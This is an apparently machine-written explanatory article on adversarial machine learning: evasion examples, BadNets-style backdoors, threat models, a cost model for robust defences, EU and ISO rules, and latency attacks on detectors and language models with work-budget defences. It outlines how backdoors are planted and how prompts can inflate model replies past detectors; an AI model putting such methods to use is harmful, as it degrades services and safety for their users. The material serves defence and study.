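# Choosing adversarial defences by the property a system must protect: availability, integrity and safety of perception

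## The attacks, the three properties and the four kinds of defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Such systems filter email, flag malicious software, check faces against identity documents and find road signs in camera images, and somebody may gain when any of them fails. An attack comes either through the data a model learns from or through the inputs it handles afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, leaves attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to ordinary computer security.

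### One classifier and two ways to attack it

A neural network that classifies road signs receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It returns a score for every class of sign, such as stop, speed limit or give way, and the class with the highest score is its answer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on labelled images with the correct labels, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce it.

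An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model handles it wrongly, or at unusual cost. The best-known one, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it with a method that turns the machinery of training around. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss changes with each input value, and then moves every value by the same small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

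x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the weights and J the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Changes this small matter because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. With n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the sum moves by about 10.5, though no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.03, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks behave linearly enough for the same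 method to work.

The attacker does not need access to the image file. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes how black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier assign the sign to a class chosen in advance, even in video from a moving vehicle. The panda and the stickers are both evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates only the inputs to a trained model.

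A poisoning attack comes earlier, through the model's training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier on data that included mislabelled images of stop signs carrying a small mark, such as a yellow Post-it note. The network learned to associate the mark with the wrong label. It still classified ordinary signs almost as well as a network trained on clean data, so a customer who checked its accuracy would have noticed nothing. Behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. Other poisoning attacks use no trigger and either reduce the model's overall performance or change its answer on a few inputs chosen by the attacker.

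Evasion attacks and backdoors are easy to confuse because both can involve a stop sign with something stuck to it. In an evasion attack, the network has not been tampered with, and the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to defeat it. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any mark, including an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a complete defence against evasion, since a neural network's purpose is to treat inputs differently according to their features. This expectation is reasonable, and it means that hardening a model against small changes to its inputs does not remove the need to know where its training data and weights came from.

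### What a threat model states

No defence works against every attacker, so a claim about a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, a user sends a network's design to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights. The user accepts the network only if it reaches a set accuracy on labelled images that the user has kept back. The trainer is the attacker, and wants the network to pass this check but give a wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. The trainer can change the training data, the training settings and the weights, but not the design, and never sees the images the user kept back. The suitable defences depend on the threat model. If a company trains its own model on pictures from the web, an attacker can plant pictures but cannot set the weights, and the company can search its data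 for the planted ones. The user who outsourced training cannot do this, because they cannot know what data the trainer used.

For evasion attacks, the threat model usually also limits the size of the change, commonly by allowing no input value to move by more than ε. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, set ε at 8/255 of the full range for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand classes. Stickers on a sign break this rule because they change a few pixels by a large amount. A model that withstands every change within 4/255 may still fail against a sticker, so a buyer who worries about stickers needs a different test.

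Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, they need neither the weights nor the outputs. They build a substitute model, craft an adversarial example against it, and try that example once on the real target. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat, arguing that companies guard their weights and can stop most black-box attacks by limiting queries. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) follows the older computer security practice of overestimating the attacker when in doubt.

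When choosing a defence, the older habit of overestimating the attacker is safer. If a product is built on a freely downloadable model, its weights are not secret. A limit on queries also has to be tight, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Overestimating the attacker includes assuming an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

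### Availability and integrity

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property the attacker wants to violate. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access" to the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the outputs the attacker wants. They also include privacy compromise, in which training data or the model itself leaks. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, in which an attacker gets round the owner's restrictions. Privacy and misuse need different defences, so the rest of this comparison leaves them out.

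For the sign classifier, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is an integrity violation. Availability fails if an attacker finds an image that takes the system far longer to process than a normal one, which delays the answers to everyone's images. This is a latency attack, or an energy-latency attack in Vassilev and colleagues' terms. *Odyssey*, a report from the research organisation MITRE (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), calls it a sponge attack and counts a model as unavailable when it runs unacceptably slowly or not at all. The same method of attack can violate different properties. Poisoned data can ruin a model for all its users, which NIST's taxonomy counts under availability, or plant a backdoor, which it counts under integrity.

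The distinction is older than the present wave of neural networks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew it for programs that detect intrusions into a computer network, and their 2010 paper worked it out for spam filters. Such a program makes one decision, to admit or to block, and so it can err in two ways. An attack on integrity lets bad items through (false negatives). An attack on availability makes the filter block good ones (false positives). The 2010 paper crosses this pair with the attacker's route, through the training data or through the inputs of a finished filter:

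| Route of the attack | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: real mail does not reach its reader |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The spammer sends harmless messages that contain the words of a planned spam in another order. After retraining, the filter admits the spam. | The attacker sends spam padded with everyday words. After retraining, the filter blocks everyday mail. |
| Inputs | The spammer replaces telltale words with rarer synonyms. | The attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign. Bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. |

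The same taxonomy also places attacks on a scale from targeted, aimed at one message or person, to indiscriminate. For example, a merchant might use a targeted attack to make a filter block visitors to one competitor's shop.

The meaning of "availability" has changed. In the 2006 paper, availability fails when errors of both kinds become so frequent that the system is useless. In 2010, it fails mostly through false positives. The NIST definition also covers timeliness. Barreno and colleagues came close to describing the latency attack in 2010, when they imagined someone sending a mail server many messages with pictures because a filter takes much longer to analyse a picture than text. But they found few attacks on availability through the inputs of a learned component, and suspected that people who wanted to disrupt a service had easier ways to do it.

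In all these cases, availability means that the system gives usable answers in time to those entitled to them. Wrongly blocked mail and a queue that never clears both violate this definition. They need different remedies, so a supplier who promises to protect availability should say which of these failures the product prevents. Integrity also needs a broader definition for systems that do more than admit or block, such as a sign classifier, which does not sort its inputs into good and bad. The broader definition is that an attacker cannot make the system give a wrong answer.

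### Safety of perception

Availability and integrity can be stated for a model on its own. Safety of perception means that errors or delays in sensing the physical world do not lead to harm, so it also depends on what happens outside the model. NIST's taxonomy does not include it among attackers' objectives, and it would fit badly there because fog or a dirty lens can cause the same accident as an attack. Winder and colleagues come closer to covering it. They separate consequences for the model from consequences for the larger system, and point out that an attacker who influences a computer's decisions can cause damage in the physical world.

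Gu and colleagues note that a vehicle that misclassifies a stop sign may carry on through the intersection without stopping. Whether it does, and whether anyone gets hurt, depends on things outside the classifier, such as a map that marks the junction, a second sensor, a controller that brakes for crossing traffic, or an empty road. A latency attack can also cause a collision, even if every label is correct. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers almost 14 metres a second, so if a correct "stop" label arrives half a second late, the car has travelled almost seven metres further.

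A model can also fail while the system around it stays safe. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that stickers that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign did not fool the best object detectors of the time, which have to find the sign in a whole scene before naming it. The paper also notes that attacks that work on image files often fail in physical space. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attack on a detector has to succeed in many candidate boxes of different sizes and survive changes of distance, angle and light. But they also describe ShapeShifter, an attack designed for exactly those conditions. *Adversarial camera stickers* presents a different attack, which puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the sign untouched. Tests of the classifier alone would miss most of these strengths and weaknesses of the whole system.

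### Four kinds of defence

In a vehicle, the classifier is one stage of a pipeline. A camera captures an image, software prepares it, the classifier assigns it a class, and a controller acts on that class. The four main families of defence apply at different points in this pipeline.

Input filtering changes every image before it reaches the model, to try to destroy whatever an attacker added. A simple filter rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale, which removes many tiny changes. Blurring and compression work similarly. More elaborate filters use a generative model, trained on ordinary images, to rebuild a clean version of the input. Fenaux and colleagues call this family input purification, and "preprocessing" is also a common name. Filtering leaves the classifier unchanged, so it is easy to add to a system that somebody has bought rather than built. However, it adds computation for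 every input, attacked or not. Rounding takes almost no time, but a large generative model can need more computing than the classifier it protects. Filters also remove real detail, which lowers clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Detection checks whether an image is an attack without changing the image. A detector may examine the image itself, the activity inside the network, or how much the model's answer changes when the image is altered slightly. It computes a score, and the system rejects inputs beyond a threshold or passes them to a person. The detector can run before the model or beside it, and it adds computation. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that handles 100,000 legitimate images a day wrongly flags 1,000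 of them. Human review also takes time. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake sites that collect passwords, which passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, investigators identified 100 adversarial examples. A detector can withhold a suspect answer but cannot supply the right one.

An ensemble runs several models, or several sensors, and combines their outputs into one decision, for instance by majority vote. It replaces the single model in the pipeline, and the combining rule sits just before the controller. An ensemble is meant to make an input crafted against one member fail against the rest, which requires the members to err in different ways. They may not, since Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Five models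 need about five times the computing of one, and if the rule waits for all of them, the decision is delayed until the slowest has finished. Clean accuracy often rises because the other members can outvote one member's chance mistakes. The false alarm rate depends on the rule. For example, a vehicle that brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle will brake for every sensor's false alarms.

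Adversarial training does its work before deployment. At each step of training, the algorithm attacks the current version of the network and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct label on the attacked inputs as well. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the new loss as a mixture:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

With α at 0.5, the value they used, clean and attacked images count equally. The aim is to raise robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The finished network is no slower than before and the pipeline needs no new part, but training takes more computation. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models. Stronger attacks usually need many gradient computations per image, whereas the fast method needs one.

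Clean accuracy usually falls as well. Among the models that Fenaux and colleagues collected, undefended ones averaged 94.02% on clean CIFAR-10 images and defended ones 87.72%; on ImageNet the averages were 75.78% and 71.66%. The defended models used several families of defence and differed in design from the undefended ones, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how much adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy.

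Three more tools work alongside these families. A work budget is a hard limit on how much work an input or a user may cause at a given stage. A certificate is a guarantee that no change to a given input, within a stated size, alters the model's answer. A fallback is what the system does when the model abstains (declines to give an answer that nobody could trust), is late, or is under suspicion. For example, the car slows down, or the email waits for a person to look at it.

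## Deciding which property comes first

Every defence takes time or money or reduces accuracy, so a system's owner cannot maximise every property. In the NIST briefing *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) gives the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as an example and concludes that organisations have to set priorities for each use. An owner can do this in four steps: trace the consequences of each kind of failure, work out who might attack, look for cheaper measures outside the model, and record the result as a testable requirement.

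### Consequences and attackers

The system's owner starts by asking what happens if the system gives a wrong answer, a late answer or no answer, and who bears the loss. Three example deployments are a public image-analysis service that labels photographs customers upload, a malware scanner that checks files arriving at a company's computers, and a vehicle camera that reads signs and finds obstacles.

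If the image service stalls, every customer's work stops, whereas a wrong label affects one customer, who can get a refund. If the scanner labels malware harmless, the malware gets in, while a late answer usually means that an employee waits for an attachment. If the scanner gives no answer, the result depends on what the computer does with unscanned files. In the vehicle, a camera failure that is detected can trigger a handover to the driver, but nobody may notice a camera that runs half a second behind. The loss may also fall on a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, so a manufacturer that counts only its own losses will rank safety too low.

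The next question is who could attack, through which channel, and what they would gain. Anyone with an account can send the image service as many pictures as its limits allow. A competitor or an extortionist might want it to stall, and a user might want a forbidden picture to pass. Malware authors earn money from files that get through, and they can buy the scanner and practise against it privately. An attacker on the road has to alter a sign or an object physically, and few people would gain from a stranger's crash. But one altered sign affects every car that passes, and fog can impair perception without any attacker. Weak motives therefore reduce the expected number of attacks on the vehicle, but safety of perception remains just as important.

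### The case against robust models

Having found a likely attack, many owners would look for a model that resists it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should look elsewhere first. Their case rests on a simple cost model. An ordinary model has accuracy A, and a robust one has accuracy A − z. A fraction p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs no more often than on others. The two models then cost the same when

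cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐ·p = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐ·p(1 − A + z)

Cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

cₐ · p · (A − z) = cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm its extra mistakes cause on all other inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition simplifies to z = A·p. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs. A robust replacement is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

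Robust models rarely come that close. Among the CIFAR-10 models in the previous section, the defended ones were on average 6.3 percentage points less accurate than the others. With that gap and equal costs, a robust model is worthwhile only if attacks make up at least 6.7% of all inputs, before counting the extra computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues put this extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Their estimate is too high for the simplest methods, as training with the fast gradient sign method takes only two or three times as much computation as ordinary training. They also cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to robust models.

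Their other reason is that attackers usually have an easier way to get what they want. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the medical record. Malware authors can hide a file's contents with off-the-shelf packing tools, without computing gradients. Attackers with imperfect knowledge also fail more often. In one evaluation that Raff and colleagues cite, their success rate was 33% or lower, compared with 100% for attackers with perfect knowledge.

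So they recommend measures outside the model. A service can ask for a credit card at sign-up, which makes anonymous probing harder. It can retrain its model every quarter, which makes attacks developed against the old version much less effective. It can also add hand-written rules that an attacker must satisfy, and check a random sample of answers by hand to limit how common undetected attacks can be.

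Several of the eight case studies support this advice. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing, which would have been a better remedy than a more robust face model. Researchers also designed a printed patch for a hat that stops face recognition from identifying the wearer. Cropping the picture would defeat the patch, and wearing it may draw a guard's attention. An attack on speaker verification needed a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone. A bank could also accept calls only from registered phones, a restriction the attack does not bypass.

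### Where the argument fails

The result depends heavily on the equal-cost assumption, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A customer who received a loan by mistake may return the money, whereas a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same 6.3-point loss of accuracy is worth accepting once about 7 inputs in 10,000 are attacks. A second correction makes the defence harder to justify. Robust models are less accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones, so robust accuracy should replace A − z on the left side of the condition. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the break-even attack rate with equal costs rises from 6.7% to 9.5%.

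Attackers' knowledge is a bigger problem for the argument. Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks as impractical for the average company, but a company that builds on a freely downloadable model or sells its model inside a product has already given attackers most of what they need. Their own example is the antivirus product Cylance, which home users could buy and take apart. Inserting strings from its list of trusted software into a malicious file made the scanner rate the file as harmless. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust methods were among the few workable remedies.

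They also rate poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic, partly because a company can cryptographically sign each item and its label and detect later changes. A signature does not help if the item was already poisoned when the company collected it. Vassilev reports that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can make generative models fail, and that few organisations own all the data they train on. Poisoning is therefore a threat worth considering for a model trained on the web.

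The attack rate, p, can also change during a deployment. Attackers repeat what works, so p can be near zero until someone publishes a method and then rise within days. Raff and colleagues accept that p can rise more slowly, as companies close the easier routes and attacks on the model become the easiest ones left. They therefore think robustness belongs in long-term plans, and they already recommend it for governments, banks and companies whose models other companies build into their products. The small number of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a file that slips past a scanner may never appear in anyone's records.

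The cost model covers only wrong answers, so it gives no guidance on latency attacks or on answers that arrive too late for the vehicle to brake. Looking outside the model first is still good advice for all three properties, but the claim that most companies can stop there is much harder to apply to a particular deployment without estimating its losses.

### Expected losses for three deployments

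The figures in the following table are invented. Each cell is the number of events in a year multiplied by the loss per event. Physical harm counts under safety of perception, whatever caused it. Other losses count under availability if an answer was late or missing, and under integrity if it was wrong.

| Deployment | Availability | Integrity | Safety of perception | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
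| Image service | 6 stalls × €20,000 = €120,000 | 2,000 wrong labels × €5 = €10,000 | none | Availability |
| … with a backup model | 6 × €500 = €3,000 | €10,000 | none | Integrity |
| … with 20 times as many altered images | €120,000 | 40,000 × €5 = €200,000 | none | Integrity |
| Malware scanner; unscanned files wait | 15 stalls × €2,000 = €30,000 | 10 infections × €50,000 = €500,000 | none | Integrity |
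| … unscanned files open | 15 × €50,000 = €750,000 | €500,000 | none | Availability |
| … with one altered file a year | €30,000 | 0.5 × €50,000 = €25,000 | none | Availability |
| Vehicle fleet | 5,000 handovers × €20 = €100,000 | 1,000 wrong warnings × €10 = €10,000 | 4 collisions × €1 million = €4 million | Safety |
| … with a cautious fallback | 20,000 × €20 = €400,000 | €10,000 | 0.04 × €1 million = €40,000 | Availability |

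A stall at the image service lasts four hours and costs €5,000 an hour, or €20,000 in total. If a small backup model with a fixed running time takes over after six minutes, the loss falls to €500 and wrong labels become the larger problem. Without the backup, wrong labels become the larger problem only if attackers get more than 24,000 altered images a year mislabelled.

Each year the scanner receives 20 files that attackers have altered to look harmless, and it misses half of them. Another 15 malicious files make it run out of time. If the computer fails closed, it holds these files back until a second scan, which delays them by a few hours. If it fails open, it opens them anyway, so each one causes an infection and an attacker no longer needs to fool the model. The choice between failing closed and failing open can therefore decide which property the owner has to protect first.

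In the vehicle fleet, the camera makes 400 dangerous mistakes a year, most of them without an attacker, and 1% end in a collision. Suppose the car slows down and alerts the driver whenever the camera's output conflicts with the map. The share ending in a collision drops to 0.01%, but the car hands over control four times as often, and these interruptions become the largest expected loss. The manufacturer should still not relax the fallback, because the €1 million stands in for injuries and deaths, which no amount of saved time can offset. It should keep a strict minimum for safety while its engineers work on reducing unnecessary handovers.

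The same arithmetic shows whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose that a hardened scanner lets through 20% of the altered files instead of 50%. With 20 such files a year, it prevents six infections and saves €300,000. If the scanner checks 10 million files a year and each false alarm costs €50, the company can accept up to 6,000 extra false alarms, or 0.06% of the files, before they cancel the savings. A robust model that loses several percentage points of accuracy on harmless files would therefore cost far more than it saved, even though each successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

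The attack rate is usually the least certain number, so an owner can calculate the rate at which the ranking changes and then consider whether the true rate might be higher. The random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend help when attacks are fairly common. If reviewers check n randomly chosen inputs and find no attack, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the image service handles 100,000 pictures a day, the 24,000 altered images that would change its ranking are about 0.066% of the yearly total. A sample of about 4,600 with no attacks would rule out such a rate at that confidence level. For the scanner, 20 files among 10 million are far too few to find this way, so its owner needs incident reports and deliberate attack tests.

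### Turning the ranking into requirements

A ranking such as "integrity first" gives a supplier nothing to test. The owner has to turn the leading property into a number under a stated threat model and set minimum levels for the others, because a defence can otherwise reach its target by ruining something else. A scanner that blocks every file has perfect protection against evasion. With invented thresholds again, the three deployments might use these:

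| Deployment | Leading requirement | Minimum levels for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Image service | 99% of other customers' pictures get an answer within 2 seconds while one account sends the slowest inputs testers can find | 90% clean accuracy; 40% robust accuracy against changes within 4/255 |
| Malware scanner | Testers who own the product get at most 20% of their altered malicious files through | At most 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless files; 99.9% of scans end within 5 seconds |
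| Vehicle camera | No collision in 3,000 test runs with altered signs, dirty lenses and delayed images | At most one needless braking per 10,000 km; a handover warning within 0.2 seconds of losing the camera |

Many owners instead begin with the property that is easiest to benchmark. Robust accuracy against small pixel changes has public test sets and ready-made attack software, so it gets into contracts even for systems whose attackers would use stickers or inputs that slow the model down. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) found that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attackers. Another mistake is to combine the properties into a single score, which lets excellent response times offset an unsafe camera. Owners also tend to rank the properties only once, before launch, but the table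 above shows that a new backup model or a changed timeout rule is reason to rank them again.

### What law and standards already fix

The law sets some minimum levels, so the owner cannot choose them. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

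*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, though researchers often use one name for both. The non-adversarial kind often concerns unintended changes in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers accidental errors in its fourth paragraph and attacks in its fifth. Under the fourth paragraph, providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they are free to choose other means.

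Latency attacks fit the article's wording less well. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a correct label that arrives late is not an error in that sense. The broader duty to resist outsiders who alter a system's performance could cover these attacks. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require the same for robust accuracy or response times under attack. A buyer who wants those figures should ask for them in the contract.

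These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the law firm Cooley lists systems for employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and biometrics among the stand-alone group. An ordinary malware scanner is not on that list, but an image service that identifies people may be.

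A high-risk system also counts as compliant with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it fulfils certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 security law for digital products. The Omnibus, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a matching provision to the AI Act. Buyers cannot infer from this compliance how the model performs under the attacks in their own threat model.

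Automated vehicles, by contrast, need approval under the EU's type-approval regulations, and most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly, as Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains. Instead, the European Commission's text of *Article 109* requires the Commission to take those requirements, including Article 15, "into account" when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A manufacturer therefore cannot determine its duties for a camera directly from Article 15, and the 2028 date does not establish when those duties begin.

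The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives engineers more detailed guidance. ISO 21448 covers functions that depend on sensors and algorithms to understand the vehicle's surroundings. It addresses functional insufficiencies, in which the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as when it misreads a stop sign in low sun. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), extends the approaches of both standards to AI components.

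Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 sets a pass mark for resistance to attacks. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as the causes of risk, but not deliberate manipulation. Its final draft has headings on redundant architectures, robust learning, unfamiliar data and safety measures during operation, but none on attacks or fail-safe plans. An attacker who alters a sign may well exploit an insufficiency that engineers would find under ISO 21448. However, how often that insufficiency appears in ordinary traffic does not show how often it will appear under attack, because an attacker can produce the rare case on purpose.

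ISO/PAS 8800 states that applications vary too much for detailed requirements on what counts as an acceptably low remaining risk. For each project, manufacturers have to build an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI components are safe enough, and carry out the hazard analysis under the vehicle-level standards. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026, so a contract that refers to it should name the 2024 edition.

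## Protecting availability: limiting the work one input can cause

Stalling is the worst failure for the image service in the previous section, and an attacker can cause it with very little traffic. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a network until legitimate requests no longer get through. Operators counter it by limiting how many requests a user may send and how large they may be. A latency attack stays within those limits because it sends few requests, all well formed and of normal size, but each makes the model do far more work than usual. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare this with an older attack in which a carefully chosen string makes a text-matching routine take its slowest path.

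### How one input becomes expensive

An object detector proposes many overlapping rectangles, called candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box, compares all the others with it, deletes those that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next box. If the boxes hardly overlap, nothing gets deleted, and n boxes require about n²/2 comparisons. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes around objects that do not exist. Groundswell, one of the attacks in the survey, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, which increases the maximum number of comparisons from about 5,000 to 180 million.

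Faster hardware is only a partial defence. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that small embedded processors run out of computing power during suppression. On desktop graphics processors, moving boxes between the graphics processor and the main processor takes most of the time.

Against a language model, the attacker makes the reply longer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit, and each token needs another pass through the network. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that delay the end of the reply, using only reply length as feedback. Commercial services often allow ten requests a minute, but five of these prompts a minute badly degraded the service on a private server with 16 accelerators. Replies took up to 100 times as long, and throughput fell to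 as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases, the service failed completely.

Some systems answer easy inputs with a small model and send uncertain ones to a larger model that uses more compute. To create a backlog at the larger model, an attacker only has to send ordinary-looking requests that make the small model uncertain.

An attacker may try to waste a battery-powered sensor's energy instead of its time. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked spiking neural networks, which communicate in brief pulses and use almost no energy while idle. The altered inputs caused 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations but left at least 98% of the predictions unchanged. An operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice such an attack.

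### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

Published slowdown figures often describe a single stage of a system. To find the effect on the whole, let T be the normal processing time, f the share of it that the attacked stage takes, and A the factor by which the attack slows that stage. The other stages still take (1 − f)T, and the attacked one now takes A·f·T. Adding the two and dividing by T gives the survey's formula for the end-to-end slowdown:

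1 + f(A − 1)

With a deadline D, the answer is late if this slowdown exceeds D/T. Solving for A gives

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose that a camera system normally takes 20 milliseconds per image, of which one stage takes 1.2, and that it has to answer within 50. The other stages take 18.8 milliseconds, which leaves 31.2 for this one, so an attacker has to slow it by a factor of more than 26 to make the system miss its deadline. A tenfold slowdown of the stage would only raise the total to 30.8 milliseconds. The stage's 6% share of the total time is realistic. SlowTrack, an attack on object tracking, slowed its target stage about 454 times and the whole camera system about 28 times, which implies roughly that share. In a language model, writing tokens can take nearly all of the time. If it takes 95%, a reply that takes 2.6 times as long to write will miss a deadline set at 2.5 times the normal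 total.

A detector may also have a fixed limit on how much work an attacker can cause. The survey describes how Monteuuis and colleagues evaluated four published attacks. They found that the detector YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to suppression and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. They concluded that, with so few boxes, suppression on a graphics processor cannot miss a deadline of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 could still take two seconds. The attacks also failed to transfer to another version or size of the detector.

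Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their attacks made detectors too slow even on an A100, a data-centre processor. But their deadline was 33 milliseconds, the time available per frame at 30 frames a second. Whether a detector is vulnerable therefore depends on the deadline as much as on the attack. An owner who reads of a hundredfold slowdown should first find out f, T and D for their own system.

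The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes. It also treats each input separately, so it leaves out the time an input spends waiting behind others.

### Where to put a work budget

The most direct defence is to limit whatever the attacker is trying to inflate, such as candidate boxes, tokens or requests to the larger model. Such a limit has a large advantage over detection, because nobody has to decide whether an input is malicious. One example in the survey is ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models whose prompts and replies got past three detectors in 98.4% to 99.8% of cases. A token limit would have stopped those replies at the same length as any others. The drawback is that it also restricts legitimate inputs that need more than the limit allows.

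A budget works only if the system applies it before the expensive step. Software from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, has a setting that limits detections to 300 by default, but it discards the surplus only after suppression has processed every candidate. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the setting to 10, the number of boxes output under attack fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, but suppression still had just as much work to do. The setting limits the work of the next stage, such as a tracker that has to match each detection with earlier ones. To bound the work of suppression itself, the system has to cap the number of boxes going in. The Ultralytics software has such a cap, set at 30,000, but YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 never pass that many boxes to suppression.

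Limiting the length of a language model's output also limits the work of generating it, because each token takes one step. This limit does not reduce the work of processing a long prompt.

An engineer can derive the cap from the deadline. Wang and colleagues model the time for suppression as the sum of a quadratic term for comparisons and a linear term for data transfer:

α·C²/S + β·C/B < T − T_b

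In this inequality, C is the number of candidates, S the speed of the comparisons and B the bandwidth between the processors. T is now the time allowed per frame, T_b is the time the detector's neural network uses, and α and β are constants that the engineer measures on the actual hardware. Suppose the network takes 13 of the 33.3 milliseconds, the quadratic term dominates, and 4,000 boxes take 10 milliseconds. The remaining 20.3 milliseconds are enough for about 4,000 × √2.03 ≈ 5,700 boxes. If the busiest real scenes produce only a few hundred candidates, this cap discards none of them in normal operation.

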